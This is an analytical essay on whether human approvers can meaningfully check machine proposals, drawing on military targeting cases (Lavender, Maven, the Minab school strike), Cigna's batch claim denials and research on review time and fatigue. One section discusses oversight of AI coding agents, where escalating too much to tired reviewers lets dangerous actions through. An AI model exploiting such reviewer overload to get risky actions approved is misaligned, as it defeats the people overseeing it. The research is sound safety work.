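The list rightly covers more than changes to code. For example, if members of an armed group learn that frequently changing phones attracts attention, they may stop doing it. A larger share of the people the software still flags for this reason will then be civilians, even though the code is the same. A new threshold can have a similar effect, as the earlier example of partial matches showed.

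An update can also make the approver less effective. A new version may make fewer errors on its own but leave operators with errors that are harder to spot, as with the face recognition software at its strictest setting. Retesting only the software would not reveal this problem.

Deciding what to review and when may be hard for a system like Britain's planned Digital Targeting Web, a network for finding and striking targets. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026) describes it as an "adaptive, secure and evolving set of digital services". RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web* (2026) notes that it was never intended to deliver a single product.

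A full legal review of every update to such a network would be impractical. Reviewers could instead set a maximum error share and a minimum detection rate for operators in advance, and require a new review when a trial shows that an update has breached either limit. They would have to refresh the test cases regularly, because old ones would not reflect how the enemy now behaves.

### The official wordings compared

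Governments and international bodies use several similar phrases for the human role in the use of force. The table compares what each phrase and the policy around it require for each of the three things an organisation can give an approver.

| Wording | Time | Information | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Meaningful human control" (the ICRC and many campaigners) | Enough for the control to be real, but no figure | Implied, because nobody can control what they do not understand | A person must control the use of force |
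| "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (United States) | No minimum | Clear interfaces, feedback on system status and data sources that staff can audit | Operators can activate and deactivate system functions |
| "Appropriate human oversight" and "context-appropriate human involvement" (United Kingdom) | No minimum | Not specified in either phrase | Varies, and may consist of limits set in advance |
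| "Appropriate levels of judgment and care" (NATO) | No minimum | AI applications should be understandable and traceable | People can disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves |
| "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" (Geneva talks) | Depends on context | Implied by "judgement" | Implied by "control" |

"Meaningful human control" became prominent in 2013 through a British campaign group also called Article 36. Of these wordings, it comes closest to testing whether the person affects the outcome, because someone whose involvement makes no difference does not have meaningful control. However, its supporters have not agreed on what makes control meaningful, and Just Security considers the phrase as ambiguous as the American one. For example, it is unclear whether an officer has meaningful control if they can cancel any strike but see no evidence about the target.

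The US wording refers to judgment rather than control, which allows more distance between the person and the attack. A commander can exercise judgment by choosing an area and a type of target, and then let the weapon select what to hit. The standard therefore does not require a person to approve each target.

In 2016 the United States told the United Nations that it had deliberately left "appropriate" vague because the right level of judgment depends on the environment in which a weapon operates. This is a reasonable argument against a single rule for every weapon. A ship could not defend itself against a salvo of missiles if an officer had to study each one for ten minutes, and Directive 3000.09 accordingly exempts several supervised defensive systems from senior review. But the argument does not justify leaving the standard vague for a particular weapon. The Pentagon could require each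 programme to specify in writing how long operators will have, what evidence they will see and who may refuse a strike.

The U.S. Department of Defense directive is more specific about information, but mainly information about the machine. It requires interfaces that show the system's status and make clear which actions fall to the operator and which to the system. An operator could know that the system is working normally and still have no evidence that the proposed target is a fighter. The data sources must also be transparent to "relevant personnel", but these could be engineers rather than the person who approves the strike.

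The directive requires a weapon to complete an attack within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions, or else stop or obtain further input from the operator. This requirement limits how long an approval stays valid but not how quickly someone may give it.

An example in Just Security shows why such limits are hard to apply. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation of tanks that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may search for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. The commander approved an attack on the group, and the drones would have to identify which vehicles had been part of it.

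The UK Ministry of Defence's 2024 rules on AI call for "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. *Killing By Code*, by the campaign group Drone Wars UK, criticises another British phrase, "context-appropriate human involvement", as vague. "Involvement" is the weakest noun in the table, since someone who clicks "approve" without reading is still involved. The 2022 policy that set out this phrase also accepts limits set by people in advance as an alternative to real-time supervision.

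NATO's wording comes from the principles for responsible use in its 2021 AI strategy and closely resembles the US military's ethical principles for AI. NATO adds that humans must be clearly responsible. That helps only if the responsible person also has the means to prevent a mistake. Otherwise the rule could produce the "moral crumple zone" described earlier.

The Geneva phrase combines the American preference for "judgement" with the campaigners' preference for "control". This is an improvement, because a person needs information to exercise judgement and authority to exercise control. But "context-appropriate" lets the amount of both vary, and a state that wants to move quickly could argue that the pace of battle is part of the context.

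### The order to rewrite the US directive

The US standard may soon change. In January 2026 Pentagon head Pete Hegseth ordered the department to adopt a policy requiring AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Liang (2026) writes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the order implied a reassessment of earlier restraints. The Pentagon then took coercive action against Anthropic, which had refused to remove contractual safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

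On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that told the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. The deadline passed in early September, but no new version appears to have been published by early December. Just Security argued for updating the directive rather than overhauling it. Its suggestions include defining how narrow a "specific target group" must be and clarifying where the directive places AI agents that propose courses of action to commanders.

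Some members of Congress want to put the existing standard into law. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill, which would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" and, unlike the directive, specify much of what that involves. According to Liang, the bill would require that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene, shut it down and take manual control. Operators would also receive adequate monitoring data, and the system would record the data and logic it used to select targets.

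These provisions would strengthen authority and information. The records would be especially useful because investigators could use them to determine whether an approver had any chance of noticing a mistake. The committee also proposed a repository of failures and near misses. If it included wrong proposals that operators had rejected, it would help show how often human review works. But none of the measures Liang lists sets a minimum review time or limits the number of decisions per operator.

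The draft would also make the Pentagon's independent testing office responsible for ensuring that these systems work as expected in realistic conditions. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Testing operators and software together thoroughly takes staff and time, so the cut could weaken the requirement even if Congress passed it.

The Senate committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of military AI and largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons, though its bill would ban their use for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The House committee's version would direct the Pentagon to update its own policy, but it is less detailed and leaves the Pentagon more discretion. In the summer of 2026, Liang judged that passage of the Senate provisions was uncertain. The two chambers must agree on one text before any of it becomes law.

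### Britain's plan for faster targeting

The Digital Targeting Web is meant to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons across the British armed forces. The government announced it in May 2025 and pledged more than £1 billion. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, writes that the first elements are due in 2026. The government has accepted a recommendation to deliver the web in 2027.

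One of the UK Ministry of Defence's guiding principles for companies is "Assume automation; prove trust". The ministry wants processes that run at machine speed, with explanations and audit trails that nobody can alter. It also wants software that finds potential targets in all available data and presents them to users automatically.

People keep a role in this plan, but the ministry describes that role confusingly. Its requirements for human-machine teaming state that humans must remain in the loop, "augmenting decision making rather than taking the decisions". Read literally, this would leave the decisions to the machine. The ministry probably meant that the AI should support human decisions, because operators in the accompanying scenario validate the AI's outputs and check that they comply with the rules of engagement. A company building the system would need to know which reading is right.

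The stated aim of this teaming is to shorten the whole targeting process. The ministry requires that decisions stay robust and that the AI operate within the legal framework for targeting, but none of these requirements reserves time for validation. If shortening the operator's check is the easiest way for a supplier to meet the speed target, the design will tend to shorten it.

The project's core team has gone further, with a principle that "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo, not constrain it", which UK Defence Journal quotes from the first RUSI paper. The RUSI researchers reply that safeguards are additional steps, so they inherently slow a process down. They compare the principle to expecting friction to speed up a moving object.

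Some legal work done before a war can save time later. If lawyers decide in advance which kinds of factory are lawful targets, for instance, officers need not debate the question before each strike. This does not help them tell whether a particular building is such a factory, and an army cannot complete that check in advance if the answer may change.

RUSI also expects that in a large war, ministers and senior officials would have to leave most strike decisions to mid-level or even junior commanders. Delegation could add reviewers and give each more time, but it could also weaken their authority in practice, since a junior officer may find it harder to delay a strike that a superior wants. RUSI recommends that armed forces develop clear frameworks for meaningful human control in automated targeting.

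### The Geneva mandate

International negotiators have two years to produce something more precise. On 21 November 2026, a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva gave a group of government experts a mandate to draft an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028. The convention restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, and its 128 member states decide by consensus.

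Jurist, a legal news service, reports that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons. The states will decide after the text is drafted whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The Swiss ambassador who presided called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate for binding rules.

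Even a binding protocol might not apply to the approvals that matter most for decision-support systems. The United Nations guidance that Jurist cites defines autonomous weapons as those that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. A system whose operator must approve each target arguably falls outside this definition. Unless the drafters specify what counts as intervention, a state could exempt a weapon from the protocol by adding an approval button, even if the operator has no time to examine the target.

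## What has been reported about review time

None of these official standards sets a minimum review time, and armed forces rarely publish how long their approvers take. Outsiders rely mainly on anonymous accounts given to journalists and a few internal records that reached the press. Much of the debate concerns the US air campaign against Iran, an American health insurer's bulk denial of claims, and an Israeli system that listed suspected fighters in Gaza.

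### The officers' account of Lavender

In April 2024, +972 Magazine, a publication run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, and its sister publication Local Call described how the Israeli military used a system called Lavender in Gaza. The article, *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), draws on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said the software marked people as suspected members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including the lowest ranks. In the first weeks of the war, according to the article, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, and their homes, for possible air strikes.

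Before the war, the army reserved this kind of targeting for senior commanders. An officer had to collect evidence of the person's role and find out where they lived. Intelligence staff could do this case by case while the list had only a few dozen names.

In the officers' account, the army then gave sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists. Nobody had to check why the software had chosen a person or look at the raw intelligence behind the choice. One officer told Abraham of normally spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. The army assumed any woman on the list was a mistake, because the armed groups had no women in their military wings. This check could catch women the software had marked, but not men the software had marked wrongly.

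The 20-second figure is one officer's estimate of their own review time, not a measured average. The officer also said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp", which suggests that colleagues worked in a similar way, but nobody has published their review times.

The article also reports that, about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's choices by hand and found that it had correctly identified a link to Hamas in 90% of them. The army then authorised wider use of the lists. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the other 10% could include people who shared a name with a Hamas member or had inherited a member's phone number.

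That 10% is the share of the software's proposals that are wrong before anyone reviews them. The error rate after review would also be close to 10% if the officers' checks caught almost nothing, as the 20-second account implies. But the army has not published the sample, so outsiders cannot tell what counted as a correct result or whether the accuracy held as the list grew. A link to Hamas is also a looser standard than membership of its military wing. The 37,000 are people the software marked, not people the army attacked, so a tenth of that figure is not an estimate of mistaken strikes.

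The Guardian published a similar report at the same time, but this is not independent confirmation, because +972 had shared its accounts with the newspaper (Fortune, 2024) and both reports rely on the same sources (The Conversation).

### The Israeli military's reply

The Israeli military rejected this account. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database that cross-references intelligence sources to give analysts up-to-date information about members of armed groups, and said the database was not a list of people the army could attack.

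The military said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that the target meets the definitions in international law and further restrictions in the directives. It also said it assesses the expected military advantage and harm to civilians for each target, and it denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

Part of this dispute is about words. A database that combines intelligence on tens of thousands of people can work as a target list if officers treat it as one, whatever its formal purpose. The more important disagreement is about what analysts did. The reply describes what the rules required, while the officers described what happened during particular weeks. Both accounts could be accurate if staff disregarded the rules or commanders relaxed them for a time. The six officers may also have seen only part of the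 process, and other analysts may have already examined the targets they approved.

The military's records could settle most of this dispute. The orders in force in October and November 2023 would show whether anyone had waived the independent examination. Access logs would show when an analyst opened each file, which evidence they looked at and when they decided. The logs would support the military if analysts regularly opened raw intelligence and refused targets, and the officers if analysts spent a few seconds on a summary page and then approved. The results of the accuracy check would show how investigators had defined an error.

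Israel does not appear to have released any of these records. A US congressional commission included Abraham's original article, by then more than two years old, in the documents it collected for a hearing on military AI in 2026.

### Maven and the strikes on Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used the Maven Smart System, a program from the data analytics company Palantir that combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff plan strikes. In a video that KTVZ describes, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, showed how Maven can identify potential targets and move them into a workflow for military leaders to consider. Stanley said staff used to do this in eight or nine separate systems and moved the detections along by hand.

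US officials have been fairly open about how much they relied on Maven. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that senior officials credited it with identifying top-priority targets and helping to choose the weapons. The role of Claude, Anthropic's model, is less clear. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but the New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets and instead works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The difference matters for oversight because a person still has to work out whether a point of interest is a target, but may only have to agree when the software suggests a target.

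The pace of targeting is better established. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In May, US Central Command leader Admiral Brad Cooper told senators that American forces had used 13,629 munitions. That is close to the number of targets Shoker and Dorsey give for the first 38 days, but the figures aren't equivalent because a single target may take several munitions.

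Admiral Cooper also said in a video statement carried by Newswav that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". The statement does not specify how many people share the work, what they see or how long they have. No figure comparable to Lavender's 20 seconds has emerged for Iran. Commanders may have spent hours on some targets and hardly any time on others.

More is known about the staff who deal with harm to civilians. Central Command's civilian harm team used to have ten people, but an official told The Intercept (2026) that only one remained. Officials expected a backlog of several years because that person had not finished the cases from earlier US strikes in Yemen. Cooper said in May that the 13,629 munitions had led to one active investigation of civilian casualties. That ratio is a very poor measure of how often the strikes went wrong, because one person cannot investigate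 hundreds of reported incidents at once.

Senior members of the House Armed Services Committee admitted in NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* that they lacked a clear picture of how AI was being used. The committee's chair, Mike Rogers, said, "My plate is full already." Ansari (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, proposed that the Pentagon report to Congress within 60 days on its use of AI to plan, carry out and evaluate the strikes up to 10 June. Such a report could help establish what the approvers did if it covered review times and refusals as well as the software.

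### The Minab school strike

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian deaths, identified by name at least 157 people who were killed, including 123 children, none older than 13. A UN fact-finding mission reported the same numbers, attributed the attack to two American cruise missiles and found reasonable grounds to believe it was a war crime.

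As of June, the United States had not officially admitted harming civilians, though it had said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a neighbouring base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's military. But within days of the attack, an initial internal US inquiry had found American forces likely responsible, according to Stewart and Ali (2026) of Reuters.

The mistake seems to have begun years earlier. The school stood less than 100 yards from an IRGC naval installation and had once been inside its perimeter. A wall between them appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images cited by Air Force Times. By 2026 the school had a "vivid website and yearslong online presence", according to the title of a Business Standard article, so anyone who searched for it could have found it.

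According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder, at least one American intelligence analyst noticed and recorded changes at the site years before the strike, but others missed the note, and the systems that held the information did not exchange data. In July 2026, Senator Tim Kaine's office (2026) published a letter asking the Pentagon why the school had stayed on the target list for years after American intelligence warned that it should come off.

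Early reports played down AI's role. The Washington Post (2026) reported in March that the strike was probably due to an intelligence error on the target list. The New York Times wrote that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* attributed the error to people. Semafor adds that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new images with old ones. It was unclear whether anyone had asked for a comparison.

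Later accounts describe a larger role for software. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that relied on people involved in the internal review. They said that military records still labelled the school as an IRGC facility, and that Maven then recommended it for attack on the first day. They also said that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that the software had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site before the strike, and Bloomberg linked this partly to the staff cuts.

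CNN's sources blamed haste, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). They said that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency". If so, the software flagged the weak evidence and people overrode it, which is almost the opposite of automation bias.

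These reports are broadly compatible. People left a wrong entry in the records, Maven may have carried it into a list of recommendations, and people then approved it without resolving existing warnings. In none of the accounts did AI invent the target or launch the attack. The accounts differ on why approval failed. An approver who never saw the analyst's note lacked information, whereas one who dismissed an alert had at least a sign that the information was old. Fixing the first problem requires connecting the records, while fixing the second requires commanders who will accept a delay.

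The Pentagon could clear up much of this by publishing its findings, which investigators gave to Central Command in April, according to Egypt Independent. By 23 October it had not published them or named a release date. An official said the delay was because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. Bloomberg had reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections in November, but the findings do not appear to have come out since. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that a human made the final decision, but this was his personal assessment, not a finding of the inquiry.

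Witnesses in Congress raised the same concerns on 16 September, saying that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). This appears to be the hearing announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), with witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and other institutions. They were outside experts rather than the officers who had approved the strikes, so they could not testify to how long anyone had looked at the Minab file.

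The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reported in September that Central Command had tightened its targeting rules and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Software that compares recent satellite images with old ones could well have flagged the new wall in Minab. But the flag would have helped only if someone had to resolve it before approving the strike, and CNN's account suggests that warnings alone were not enough.

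### Cigna's batch denials

The evidence about review time is much stronger for Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, because it comes from the company's own records. In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months of the previous year, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

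The doctors used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". It checked whether Cigna accepted the tests and treatments on a claim for the patient's diagnosis. If not, the system proposed a denial, which a doctor could sign without opening the patient's file.

Cigna doctors signed these denials in batches. "We literally click and submit," said a former Cigna doctor quoted in Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, adding that it took ten seconds to do 50 at a time. Becker's notes that many states require medical directors to review patient files. A signature on a batch shows that a doctor took part, but not necessarily that the doctor knew anything about the individual patients.

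Cigna disputed the reporting. It said that it uses the technology to check that doctors have submitted the right codes for some common, inexpensive procedures, and that this helps it pay them faster. The company argued that because the check takes place after treatment, it does not deny anyone care. Doctors can resubmit a claim with the correct code, and patients can appeal.

This is a reasonable defence of an automatic check on paperwork. A simple rule can detect a wrong code, and a doctor who studies the file for ten minutes may add nothing. But ProPublica found that Cigna rejected these claims as "not medically necessary", which is a judgment about the patient's treatment. A patient may have had a good medical reason for an unusual test, which the doctor could find only by looking beyond the codes. When an insurer refuses payment after treatment, the patient may have to pay the bill.

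The records do not show how many denials were wrong. After the report, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the chair of a House committee, wrote to Cigna about its reversal rates for prior authorisations, which are requests for approval before treatment. According to figures ProPublica cites from the letter, about 80% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed. Rodgers argued that if that rate were typical of PxDx, many policyholders were probably paying for care that Cigna should have covered. The PxDx rate may differ, because these figures concern a different kind of decision. Rates of successful appeal can also mislead, since people are more likely to contest a denial if they have a strong case, while others may simply pay.

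In 2023, two Cigna members, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley, filed a proposed class action against the company in California. According to The Hospitalist, they accused Cigna of failing to conduct the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require. In March 2025 the judge dismissed parts of the case and let others continue. At that stage a court considers whether the allegations, if true, would support a legal claim, so the ruling did not establish how Cigna's doctors had reviewed the insurance claims.

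### What an average review time can reveal

A very short review time is most useful for showing what a reviewer could not have done. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, and a doctor who does not open the file cannot take its contents into account. Similarly, the officer who took 20 seconds to confirm that a target was male could not also have compared several intelligence sources, though someone else might have done so earlier.

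An average can still hide large differences between cases. If a doctor spends 0.2 seconds on each of 99 denials, as in the batch procedure, and 100 seconds on one more, the average is again about 1.2 seconds, but only one patient has received even a brief review. It would help to know how the times were distributed, and whether the longer reviews went to the cases that most needed them.

The work included in the figure also matters. An approver may need little time if a colleague has just spent an hour checking the same case. Israel's reply, which describes an independent examination by analysts, implies something like this. But earlier work can replace the approver's check only if it answered the same question. For instance, Cigna's staff could decide in advance which tests usually suit a diagnosis, but not whether a particular patient had an unusual need.

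A long review does not prove that the approver could have caught a mistake. An officer who spent an hour with the old records on Minab might have become more certain that the school was a military building. Another officer with a current satellite image might have noticed the wall and the separate entrance in less than a minute. Records can also overstate review time, because a file may stay open while the reviewer does something else.

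For these reasons, a detection rate cannot be calculated from review times of 1.2 or 20 seconds. That would require independently establishing which proposals were wrong and counting how many of them the approvers refused. Israel, the Pentagon and Cigna do not appear to have published such a count.

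## Time and volume: how much a person can review

When an organisation sets the number of approvers and the number of proposals they must decide, it also sets how long they can spend on each one, even if nobody has calculated it.

### The time available for each proposal

The calculation needs three numbers:

available review time = reviewers × working seconds per reviewer / number of proposals

Ten people on eight-hour shifts work a total of 80 hours a day. If software sends them 200 proposals a day, they have 24 minutes for each. If it sends 14,400, they have 20 seconds. Both figures assume that nobody takes a break, attends a meeting or writes anything up. If those things take a quarter of the shift, the 24 minutes fall to 18 and the 20 seconds fall to 15.

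The result is an average, so reviewers can give one case more time only by giving others less. At 14,400 proposals a day, one 20-minute review uses the time available for 60 proposals.

One Israeli officer recalled a review time of 20 seconds per target. At that rate, reviewing the 37,000 names reportedly on Lavender's list would take about 206 hours, which ten people could finish in less than three working days. At 20 minutes per name, it would take about 12,300 hours, or 154 working days for the same ten people. Nobody has reported that one team reviewed all 37,000 names, but an army that wants to use such a list within days has to accept short checks, find a very large staff or shorten the list.

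### Why queues make reviewers hurry

Dividing the day evenly among proposals overstates how much time a reviewer has for each one during busy periods, because proposals arrive unevenly. Twenty may come in one hour and two in the next, and a reviewer cannot save spare time from a quiet hour for a busy one.

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, describes the effect. In the simplest model, one reviewer takes proposals in order of arrival, and both the arrivals and the review times vary at random. The load, ρ, is the share of working time that reviews take up. The average wait before a review begins is then:

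average wait = average review time × ρ / (1 − ρ)

At 80% load, the average wait is four times as long as the average review, and at 95% it is nineteen times as long. If reviews average ten minutes, the wait is 40 minutes at 80% load and more than three hours at 95%. At 100%, the queue grows without limit. Waits are shorter if several reviewers share a queue or if every review takes the same time, but they still rise steeply as the load approaches 100%.

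Under these conditions, working slightly faster shortens waits considerably. A reviewer at 95% load who cuts the average review from ten minutes to eight reduces the load to 76% and the average wait from 190 minutes to about 25. Everyone waiting notices the shorter wait, but a missed error may be discovered months later or not at all.

Hospital staff also tend to speed up as their workload rises. *Impact of Workload on Service Time and Patient Safety* linked a 20% increase in load to 30 seconds less for each patient transport, and a 10% increase to a stay two days shorter after heart or chest surgery. But in 203 California hospitals, *Past the Point of Speeding Up* found that patients stayed longer as the wards filled, and hospitals began to discharge people early only after occupancy passed a tipping point.

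When a review queue grows, managers can at least see that reviewers are overloaded. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies measure how long their staff take to review and fix problems that AI monitors have correctly flagged, because a surge of flags can delay human action until it is too late. This measure would miss reviewers who skim during a surge, because skimming keeps the queue short. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the overload of human reviewers "oversight saturation" and likewise warns that it can go unnoticed for a long time before a failure exposes it.

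### A model of a reviewer who tires

The calculations so far treat the last review of the day as equal to the first. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who gets worse as requests accumulate. Software gives each action that an AI coding agent proposes a risk score from 0 to 100. It lets actions with low scores proceed and escalates the rest, which means that it sends them to a person. The reviewer's reliability, r, is the chance of catching a dangerous action, and it depends on the number of reviews so far, ℓ:

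r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − s × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews they can do before they tire. After that, their reliability falls by s with each review until it reaches a floor, r_min. Turan sets s at 0.02 and r_min at 0.2, so a reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, half of them at the 50th, and one in five from the 65th onwards.

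Turan applied the model to 125 agent actions, chosen mainly because they were hard to judge, and labelled them by hand. Of these, 42 were safe, 52 needed approval and 31 should have been blocked. The last two groups count as dangerous. The simulation then varied the share of actions that the software escalated.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest escalation rate | Danger let through at that rate | Danger let through if everything is escalated |
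|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, about 47 of the 83 dangerous actions got through when the software escalated everything, compared with about 35 at the safest escalation rate. Software that escalates too little lets dangerous actions through by itself, but if it escalates too much, a tired reviewer approves them.

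Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people. The advantage of escalating less follows from that assumption, as Turan acknowledges, and the real curve could be much flatter or steeper. Reviewers could also recover after a break, which the formula does not allow for. In one respect the model overstates reviewers' accuracy, because it assumes they make no mistakes when fresh. The labels are also one person's judgment. When Turan had a language model label the same actions in the role of three different reviewers, the three sets of labels agreed only moderately.

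The result also depends on how well the software chooses which actions to leave out of review. Even an exhausted reviewer in this model catches one dangerous action in five, so every review adds some chance of a catch. If the software skipped actions at random, escalating fewer could never increase the average number of dangerous actions caught. Escalating fewer helps here because the software's scores, though poor on such hard cases, remove enough harmless actions to leave the reviewer less tired when reviewing the dangerous ones.

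Selective escalation has some support outside this model. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which targeted escalation detected about 15% more than blanket review at the same false alarm rate of 1%. But even a selective system can create a lot of work. If it wrongly escalates 1% of a million harmless actions, people receive 10,000 unnecessary requests, which would take about 333 hours to review at two minutes each.

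### How attention holds up over a shift

Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied how people detect less during a long watch, a decline they call the vigilance decrement. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace the research to Norman Mackworth's experiments, in which people watched or listened for brief signals and missed more of them after the first half hour. A half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. According to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*, the decline typically appears within 20 to 35 minutes, and half of it occurs in the first 15.

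Researchers still disagree about what declines. Observers may become less able to tell a signal from everything else, become more reluctant to report one, or stop looking for a while. For an approver, reluctance would lower both the detection rate and the false refusal rate, while a loss of ability would bring the two rates closer together. Only the loss of ability makes refusals a poorer guide to which proposals are wrong. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, describe the decline as one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology and its explanation as a central open problem.

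Reading medical scans is closer to reviewing case files than watching for a signal that vanishes within a second, because a scan, like a file, stays on the screen. Obaro, Plumb and colleagues (2019), in *Computed tomographic colonography*, examined 5,191 bowel scans that seven specialists had read at two British hospitals. Follow-up procedures confirmed polyps, growths that can become cancerous, in 12.3% of patients whose scan was the radiologist's first of the day, but in only 7.6% of those whose scan was the fifth or later. At one hospital the radiologists also read faster as the day went on. At the other their reading times stayed the same but confirmed polyps declined similarly, so faster reading alone cannot explain the decline.

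The study was observational, so radiologists may have read some of the more likely cases first, although both hospitals normally worked in date order. Obaro and colleagues suggest spending at least 20 minutes on each scan and reading no more than four without a break. If people who approve complex files tire at a similar rate, even ten reviews, the smallest capacity in Turan's table, would be optimistic.

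*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York whose software had issued more than a million reminders about patient care. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept reminders. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient. But clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders, and responses to newly introduced reminders did not decline over the following months.

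Crowding and repetition therefore mattered in this study, while the total amount of work did not. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that every request tires the reviewer equally, but the data compare clinicians over whole years and could hide fatigue at the end of a day. The researchers also could not check, at this scale, whether clinicians were right to ignore a reminder. Other evidence, some of it self-reported, suggests that volume does matter. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more of them than nurses who received fewer than ten.

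An organisation can act on these findings without settling the theory behind them. It can merge duplicate requests, keep sessions short and tell reviewers which of their past decisions were wrong. Reminding reviewers to be careful is unlikely to help much.

### Rare errors and hurried decisions

Better software can make errors harder for a reviewer to catch by making them rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 100 old mammograms to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Half of them showed cancer, but they were added so slowly that cancer appeared in only about 1% of all the images. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 images in a single session, they missed only 12%. They knew that the session was an experiment, which may account for some of the difference,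 but laboratory studies have found the same pattern. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes one in which misses rose from 7% to 30% when researchers cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports tests of seven ways to help people find rare targets. Forcing them to respond more slowly did not work. The only method that did was mixing in short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it also raised the number of false alarms. Slowing people down may have failed partly because time on a task includes time spent thinking about something else. In the experiments in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, people whose minds wandered seem to have searched more slowly and less accurately, so someone reading a log of review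 times could mistake their long reviews for careful ones.

Time still matters for some errors. *Errors in visual search* found that people miss clearly visible targets almost at random, and suggested that only more time and attention may reduce these misses. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* cites an estimate that radiologists' risk of overlooking something rises by 25% when they read scans twice as fast.

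Time pressure also affects how people use a machine's advice, although *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) reports mixed results. People under time pressure over-relied on the AI more often when its advice came first than under other arrangements. People without time pressure did not show this difference. Approvers work in the less favourable order because their task begins with the machine's proposal.

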